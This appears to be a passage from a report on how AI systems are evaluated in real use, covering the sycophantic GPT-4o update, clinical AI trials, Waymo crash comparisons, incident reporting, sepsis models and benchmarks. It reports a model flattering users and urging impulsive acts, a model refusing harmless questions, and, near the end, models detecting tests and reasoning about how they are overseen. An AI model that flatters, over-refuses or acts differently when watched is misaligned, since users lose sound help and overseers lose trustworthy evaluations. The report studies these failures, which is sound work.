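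The researchers measured how many cancers screening had missed by counting those that doctors diagnosed between screenings. This count did not depend on the AI or the radiologists, much as Butt's photographs did not depend on the bomber crews' reports. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. This leaves some doubt about the benefit to patients, because the share of cancers detected can also rise if screening finds more cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial is much better evidence that AI could reduce radiologists' work without making screening worse.

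### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

Technology companies routinely run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. OpenAI ran one before updating GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to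 reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test may have measured approval correctly, but OpenAI mistakenly treated approval as sufficient evidence that the update was good for users. People can prefer answers that do not benefit them. None of OpenAI's tests before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI could have measured it in the same experiment by asking reviewers to rate how flattering the replies from both versions were, without telling them which version wrote each reply.

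The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Separate tests would not necessarily reveal this combined effect.

OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even if the A/B results are good. This is sensible, but it makes the decision depend more on judgment. Expert testers can be wrong too, and their doubts are most useful as a reason to measure something new.

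### What live experiments miss

Some effects take longer to appear than an experiment lasts. In its first statement about the update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts, which suggests they were learning from the tool. Over several years, though, clinicians who rely on such a tool might lose some of their own skill. An experiment could test this by withdrawing the tool from a random group of clinicians for a few weeks and comparing their work with that of colleagues who had never used it.

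Detecting rare harms requires very large experiments. If treatment fails for 2 percent of patients and a tool reduces this to 1.8 percent, then by a standard calculation a trial would need about 146,000 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the second Penda trial, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000. That trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospitalizations, and an independent review attributed none of them to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare, serious harm.

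Visits to the same clinician, like repeated conversations with the same user, are not independent, and counting them as if they were can make an experiment seem larger than it is. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns a tool to some of 100 clinicians, who each see 400 patients. Even if the correlation between the results of two patients of the same clinician is only 0.01, the 40,000 visits provide about as much information as 8,000 independent ones. This smaller number is the number of visits divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* is the correlation.

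Effects can also spread from one group to the other. Clinicians at Penda worked alongside colleagues in the other group and could pass on what they had learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it was. In software companies the error could go the other way. Chen and Stratton found that coding agents lengthened code reviews and increased the share of code that needed revision, so much of the gain in coding did not become additional software. If half of a company's programmers received an agent and everyone shared the same reviewers, longer waits for reviews would slow down the other half, and the agent would appear to have saved more time than it did.

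Experimenters can reduce this problem by assigning whole clinics or companies instead of individuals. But a network of 16 clinics then provides only 16 units to compare, so a few unusually good clinics in one group could determine the result. Assigning whole groups also does not account for effects on people outside the experiment, such as the friends of someone whom a chatbot has encouraged in a quarrel.

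### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and extends it to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so releasing the update to 1 percent of them would have reached about five million. A serious harm that affected one user in 100,000 would then have affected about 50 people instead of 5,000.

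*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) recommends controlled steps before broad deployment in health care, such as silent trials, pilots in clinics and staged rollouts. A silent trial works like Penda's shadow mode and can show how often a system would raise an alert, but not whether clinicians would act on it.

As an experiment, a staged release is usually weaker than a randomized trial. The first users are often volunteers or favored customers, and the company may only compare their results before and after the change. If failures fall from 10 to 6 percent, the new version may be better, or users may have had easier tasks that month. The company can partly correct for this by subtracting the change among people still using the old version. If their failure rate fell from 10 to 8 percent over the same period, the new version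 is estimated to have cut failures by 2 percentage points, not 4. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and Chen and Stratton used a version of it to compare firms that adopted AI at different times. The estimate is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if firms adopt AI just as they are becoming more productive for other reasons.

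A company can avoid most of these problems by choosing the early users at random and keeping everyone else on the old version for long enough to compare the two groups. Each stage is then a randomized trial, except the last, which leaves nobody on the old version to compare. The stages also have to last long enough for someone to notice a problem. OpenAI's rollout took about a day, and the problem became clear two days after the rollout ended.

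### Consent

METR's developers were paid volunteers who knew they were in an experiment. In the second Penda trial, clinicians and patients gave written consent, with guardians consenting for children. The first Penda study relied on Penda's general consent form, which allows the use of anonymized records for research. An ethics committee decided that patients did not need separate consent, because the study did not change the care they would have received during the rollout.

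Consumer software companies often don't ask users for permission before each test. This seems harmless when the test changes the color of a button, and asking every time would be a nuisance. It is harder to defend when people use a chatbot for deeply personal advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the flattering model raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance, and the people in its A/B test received that model first.

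OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which users could choose to try a model before release. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic than other users, so their approval alone would be weak evidence of how everyone else would react. OpenAI could compare the new model with the old one fairly by randomly giving each to half of the volunteers, without telling them which they had. It would still need to find out whether the result applied to people who had not volunteered, including those who might be more vulnerable to a harmful model.

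## Counts of accidents and reports of harm

Live experiments are usually too small to measure rare, serious harm. An analyst can instead count the harm that occurs in ordinary use, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how much the system was used. This exposure data is unusually good for driverless cars because one company, Waymo, publishes its mileage. For chatbots and most other AI systems, outsiders have only collections of reported incidents and cannot tell how much use produced them.

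### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of federal crash reports.

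In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles through June. It estimated that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

Waymo's figures cover 220.6 million miles through March 2026. Its cars had about 157 injury crashes (0.71 per million miles), compared with about 863 (3.91 per million miles) predicted by a benchmark for human drivers. They had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicted 340. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 73 instead of 139. About three crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with about 50 predicted. With so few cases, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent.

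The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). It relied on Waymo for the mileage but used its own method to decide which crashes to count. The table shows Waymo's crash rate as a fraction of the human rate, so 0.32 means Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

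| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Fraction of human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Crashes with nonfatal injuries | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Waymo hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
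| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Fifty million miles were enough to establish a large difference overall, but not for every type of crash. The three crashes with cyclists are compatible with a rate anywhere from well below the human rate to more than three times that rate. Waymo's longer record gives clearer evidence, with nine crashes that injured cyclists compared with 56 predicted.

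### What counts as a crash

Companies that operate driverless cars must report crashes to the federal government, and until June 2025 they had to include very minor ones. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers, by contrast, leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

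Teoh and colleagues dealt with this mismatch by reading the companies' descriptions of each incident. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors and the publicity that a robotaxi attracts. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

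The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which crashes are judged reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads, of which the researchers judged 25 reportable and another 39 possibly reportable. Waymo's crash rate would be about 83 percent above the human rate if all 372 were counted, but 88 percent below it if only the 25 were.

As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in all the companies' crashes. They found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42 percent of those they had judged possibly reportable and 16 percent of the rest. They took this as evidence that their count was, if anything, too high. But the third group was the largest, with 577 crashes, so these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted. This does not prove an undercount, because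 police may attend a minor crash simply because it involves a robotaxi. Even if the Waymo count were too low by the same proportion, Waymo's crash rate would still be about 64 percent below the human rate.

Waymo instead adjusts the crash rate for human drivers. An estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be 73 percent rather than 82 percent. The 32 percent is a national figure, and reporting may differ between cities.

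Crashes in which an airbag inflates are easier to compare because both sets of records identify them. Without any adjustment, Waymo had 82 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, so unreported crashes cannot explain most of the difference.

### Matching place, road and time

Some streets are more dangerous than others, so a fair benchmark has to come from people driving in similar places. Teoh and colleagues based theirs on whole urban areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table compares the resulting human rates, in injury crashes per million miles. The middle column is Waymo's published benchmark multiplied by 0.68 to remove the adjustment for unreported crashes.

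| City | IIHS benchmark | Waymo benchmark, unadjusted | Waymo benchmark, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.38 | 2.03 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.65 | 2.42 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.28 | 3.35 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.93 | 7.25 |

The first two columns nearly agree for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but for San Francisco they differ by a factor of almost four, which is more than a hemibel. Much of this gap is probably because the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city itself.

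Waymo's benchmark is the better match in principle, but the choice of area affects the size of the estimated advantage. With its own benchmark, Waymo estimates 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Using the IIHS benchmark, with the same adjustment for unreported crashes, would reduce that estimate to about 63 percent.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during the IIHS study. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would have made human drivers look safer than they are on the roads Waymo used. For the same reason, Waymo's record on city streets is weak evidence of how safe its cars will be on freeways, which the company is now preparing to use in Dallas.

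Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour for these areas. Suppose people have three crashes per million miles by day and six by night, and do 20 percent of their driving at night. Their average is then 3.6 crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that did 40 percent of its driving at night should be compared with a benchmark of 4.2. About 41 percent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If this reflects more night driving, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo.

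### Objections to the comparison

Average crash rates for human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car that beats the average may still be less safe than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring how its cars change safety on today's roads. Both comparisons are useful, but the mileage of sober, attentive drivers is very hard to estimate.

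Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. This limits where the result applies, but it does not make the comparison unfair if the human drivers drove in the same places. Quartz also describes the human drivers as "traveling identical routes during the same timeframe", which overstates how closely the benchmark matches the cars' driving.

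Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty rather than from better driving. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that IIHS counted were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang found that someone was injured in 28 percent of driverless cars' crashes and 66 percent of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 percent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Having fewer people at risk still benefits the public, unless the empty cars add traffic.

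This also makes Waymo's claim that "at least 841 people" avoided injury less certain than it sounds. Waymo subtracted its own injury crashes from the number its benchmark predicted and assumed at least one injured person per crash. The result measures prevented injuries only if people would otherwise have driven all those miles.

Waymo chose to publish its mileage and its competitors did not. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish, so Waymo's results should not be taken as typical of driverless cars, just as the bombers that returned were not typical of all bombers.

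### Crash reports without mileage

Jang tried to learn something about every company by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. The federal reports included 828 incidents from the same period as the human data. Across several definitions of a reportable crash, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the same ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

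The share of crashes of each type doesn't show which cars crash more often, because cars that had twice as many crashes of every type as human-driven cars would have the same mix of crash types. Jang therefore also used quasi-induced exposure, a method that treats how often other drivers hit a car as a rough measure of how much that car is on the road.

In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them, with a 95 percent interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The ratio for human drivers was 1. When Jang left out the largest operator, the ratio for driverless cars was 0.14, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45. This is some evidence that other companies' cars also rarely hit the vehicle in front, but the ratio does not cover their other crashes.

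The method would make driverless cars look safer than they are if their abrupt braking caused other drivers to hit them. The IIHS results make this unlikely for Waymo. Per mile, other vehicles hit its cars from behind less often than they hit human drivers' cars, or the rates were close enough that chance could explain the difference.

Jang had a language model classify the written descriptions, and its errors show a risk of automating this work. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Operators write the descriptions, and the model's classifications tended to follow their accounts. Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact for the main rear-end result.

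Whether a car was towed is a seemingly objective field, but it is a poor measure of a driverless car's crash severity, because companies tow a car that cannot resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. Reports listed 791 crashes after which only the driverless car needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did.

### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles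 per hour, so in 2016 road testing looked hopeless as a way to prove safety before release.

Waymo had driven almost the required 275 million miles by June 2026. It drove about 50 million miles between April and June, and at that pace it would cover 275 million in less than 17 months. But that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show which distance applies.

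The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than 1.09 partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts as two involvements. At this rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, but a fleet with the human rate would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

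These calculations also treat all the miles as evidence about one system. Waymo is now moving to a sixth-generation driving system and new types of car. Its older miles are still relevant, but how much they should count as evidence about the new system's safety is a matter of judgment.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public website that collects cases of harm involving AI. The OECD runs a similar monitor that searches news headlines worldwide. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the cases in such collections are typically news events and can involve any AI system.

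The cases also differ in kind. One entry describes how police in New Orleans used facial recognition software that the city had banned. The harm came from the decision to use the software, not from a mistake it made. Adding this case to one in which a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice produces a total that is hard to interpret.

The number of cases in a database is roughly the product of three things:

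cases = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

If people use AI three times as much in one year, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report the harm that occurs, the number of reported cases triples even though AI has become safer per use. Reported cases could also fall while AI became less safe per use, if a kind of failure became too familiar to be news.

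Duplicates are another problem. Even in the federal crash data, where companies must follow set rules, the IIHS researchers found that 1,692 records described only 977 incidents. Anyone building a database from news stories has to decide which stories describe the same event.

These collections are much better at showing that a kind of failure exists, because one well-documented case is enough. This is valuable when developers have not thought of the failure themselves. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A tester can turn a reported case into a test and measure how often the failure occurs.

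Public complaints can also expose a problem that a company's tests missed, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025. In widely shared posts, users showed ChatGPT encouraging people to stop taking their medication or agreeing with conspiracy theories. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have encouraged spiritual delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update, but Dai and colleagues found no equally decisive response to the Reddit reports.

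They suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter had shown how many people shared the first complaint, while the stories on Reddit looked like individual cases. This is speculation, and they acknowledge the simpler explanation that OpenAI could fix the first problem by restoring the old model. But they are right that social media favors funny or shocking failures. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong advice to people with a rare disease is unlikely to attract the same attention.

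### Pooling individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic approach called aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts if it finds a pattern. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside organization. Limiting the reports to one system makes them easier to interpret than a general collection of incidents.

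Their main example is the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report proves little, because some people would have fallen ill anyway, so analysts look for problems that appear more often than expected after a particular vaccine. Doctors first noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports showed that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking down the reports by age and sex from the start would have shown this sooner.

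Some of the same researchers developed a statistical test for this kind of excess in an earlier paper. In a made-up example, a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and a group that makes up 20 percent of applicants submits 140 of the 400 complaints of unfair treatment. If everyone were equally likely to be harmed and to complain, the group would submit about 80.

Members of the group might complain more readily than other applicants. Suppose the administrator is confident that harmed members are at most 1.5 times as likely to complain as other harmed applicants. If the group were harmed at the same rate as other applicants, it would then submit at most about 27 percent of the complaints, or 109. Chance would rarely raise this to 140, so the complaints are good evidence of excess harm. But if harmed members could be 2.5 times as likely to complain, equal rates of harm could produce 154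 complaints from the group, and 140 would not be evidence of excess harm.

The conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about who reports, which the complaints alone cannot confirm. To check it, the administrator could investigate a random sample of loan decisions, including those that drew no complaint. Without such a sample, the test could also miss real harm, because a group that was harmed twice as often but was half as likely to complain would submit exactly its proportional share of 80.

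Administrators also want to check the reports as they arrive rather than wait for a fixed total. If they repeated an ordinary statistical test at each check, they would eventually get a false alarm, because every check adds to the risk of one. The researchers use a sequential test, which limits the overall risk of a false alarm no matter how many times the administrator checks. Abraham Wald, who studied the damaged bombers, also pioneered this type of test.

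The test requires the share of applicants in each group, but not how often the system causes harm. Like Jang's comparison of rear-end crashes, it can estimate a relative risk without data on the full exposure. It cannot show whether the bank treats one applicant in ten unfairly or one in a thousand.

Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The closest working example they give is a hospital system that collected clinicians' feedback on an AI tool for writing medical notes. The feedback revealed types of error that could affect patient safety, such as mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule. Clinicians differed in how they gave feedback, and the analysis did not correct for this, so the feedback is better evidence of which errors occur than of how often they occur.

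Someone also has to look for patterns across the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Academics have found troubling trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from analyzing them together.

### Near misses

Aviation also collects reports of accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

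The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Dai and colleagues cite as a model, began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. NASA does not regulate airlines. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally does not penalize people for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly, although this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. People therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else would have discovered.

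Near misses are more common than accidents and often have the same causes, so they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. With AI systems, a doctor may correct a wrong dose in an AI-written note before signing it, or a programmer may stop an agent that is about to delete a customer database. Hospitals and software companies now have little reason to publicize such events, but they could warn each other through a shared, confidential reporting system. Legal duties to report incidents could complement this system, but they usually apply only after something serious has happened.

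Aviation has two advantages that would be hard to reproduce for AI. Pilots are trained to recognize a dangerous approach, while many users cannot tell that a chatbot's answer is wrong. Pilots also fly standard aircraft by shared procedures, so one crew's report is often directly useful to another. An AI agent's near miss may depend on the instructions and tools a company has given it, and a useful report would have to include them.

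An analyst with confidential reports would still need to know the agents' exposure, meaning the number of tasks they had performed, and to check a random sample of those tasks for near misses that nobody reported.

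## Laboratory tests compared with performance in use

Accident reports and usage logs exist only after people have begun using a system. Developers deciding whether to release a system rely mostly on laboratory tests, so it matters how well those tests predict performance in use. Few studies have compared test results with performance in use directly. In some the results nearly match, and in others the system does much worse in use.

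### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces have long divided testing into two kinds. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Department of the Air Force, describes both for aircraft. In developmental testing, engineers check that the equipment is safe to fly and meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, ordinary personnel use it in conditions as close as possible to combat, to find out whether it helps them accomplish a mission. An aircraft that fails the operational tests goes back to the engineers.

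Morse and Kimball wanted several squadrons to try a new rocket sight by firing at a towed target, which would have been an operational test. An AI benchmark is closer to a developmental test because it leaves out the users and usually the surrounding product. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2023 fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

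The National Academies conclude that the traditional sequence of laboratory tests followed by tests in use fails for AI, because a deployed model is certain to meet conditions that its training data did not cover. Its operators therefore have to keep monitoring, retraining and testing it. This is a reason not to treat the two kinds of testing as separate phases, but the difference between meeting a specification and accomplishing a purpose still matters as much for a chatbot as for a bomber.

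### Two versions of a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the patient-records software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such a model by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model therefore ranked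 37 percent of pairs wrongly, compared with the 17 to 24 percent Epic's figures implied. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

Much of the disagreement was about what to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection, so a model can score well by predicting what the doctor already suspects. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

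Epic released a second version in 2022, which it trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital could adjust this version using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each began using it. Epic's own tests had given an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86.

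| Health system | Area under the curve in use | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The developer's tests predicted performance in use well in this case. Three of the four systems scored within or above Epic's range, and Michigan scored just below it. The new version also scored higher at every site than the old one, whose results ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

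The scores ranked patients accurately but still produced many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 percent of flagged patients never developed sepsis, depending on the health system. Hospitals also could not copy one another's thresholds. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases at Michigan was less than half as high as Emory's, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have caught fewer cases.

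The 60 percent figure also leaves out some patients. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of all cases.

Field results can also mislead, because a system in use can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Some false alarms could therefore have been counted as correct predictions. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed since the new version came into use, which makes a large effect unlikely. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

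### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. An AI agent proposes a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests on it. A score of 60 percent means that the agent's changes passed the tests for 60 percent of the problems. The agent may resolve a smaller share of such problems in use, because a project's maintainers also have to accept the change.

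For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68 percent of those, so their judgments were far from consistent. After METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this, the rates still averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

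Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to detect. Others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem. The mix of problems varied by model. GPT-5's code quality, for instance, was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, so someone who relied on benchmark scores could choose the wrong model.

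METR's adjustment may make the gap look too large. If maintainers recognized some of the old human changes, they probably accepted more of them than they otherwise would have, and dividing by a higher baseline lowers the AI's adjusted score. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human programmer can revise a change after criticism. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current models.

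Automated tests can also reject solutions that work. OpenAI points out that this may happen because a project's tests often check for one particular solution. METR found this for only one of 27 problems where maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are right every time. The 544 questions come in 136 families of four similar questions. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

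| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first and last models in the table are less than 7 points apart on a single try but 29 points apart on all 16 tries. About 4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall came from refusing to answer harmless questions.

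Requiring 16 correct answers lowers any score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70 percent of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because its errors clustered on a few questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A user can expose an occasional error by asking again, but not a consistent one.

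Which figure better predicts performance in use depends on the job. The single-try figure suits a person with one question, but a company whose software must read 16 labels correctly to complete an order needs something closer to the other figure.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. This makes the set harder for models than everyday requests of the same kind, so neither figure is an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use. Individuals also made mistakes, getting the original question in each family right 91 percent of the time, even after the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved.

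### Why the results differ

The sepsis model's performance depended on the hospitals using it and the patients they treated. Version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Version 2 did better where more of the cases began in the emergency department. A developer may therefore measure accuracy correctly at three hospitals and still mislead a fourth. Users and their tasks vary far more with general-purpose AI. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software with the same model.

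Tests also tend to leave out the product built around the model. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no search engine, no ability to run code and no standing instructions, so that the results would reflect the model alone. This is sensible for comparing models, but a product that can run code may count letters perfectly even if its model cannot. Tools can also cause failures, for example when a search returns an outdated page.

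Leaked questions can raise scores. If a benchmark's questions and answers are public, they may enter a model's training data, and the model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) recounts OpenAI's argument, made in February 2026, that leaks and flawed tests had made SWE-bench Verified a poor measure of progress among the best models. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 new questions and published only 112 of them. Because the public questions are a representative sample, they can also help detect leaks. A model that did much better on them than on the private questions would probably have seen them before.

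### Models that recognize a test

Some systems behave differently because they detect a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions when the software recognized laboratory conditions. A language model may infer from the wording of a task that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and change its behavior without having been programmed to do so.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read each conversation and judge whether it was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its values or conduct, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how others will oversee or grade its work.

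| Source of conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test of conduct | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29% |

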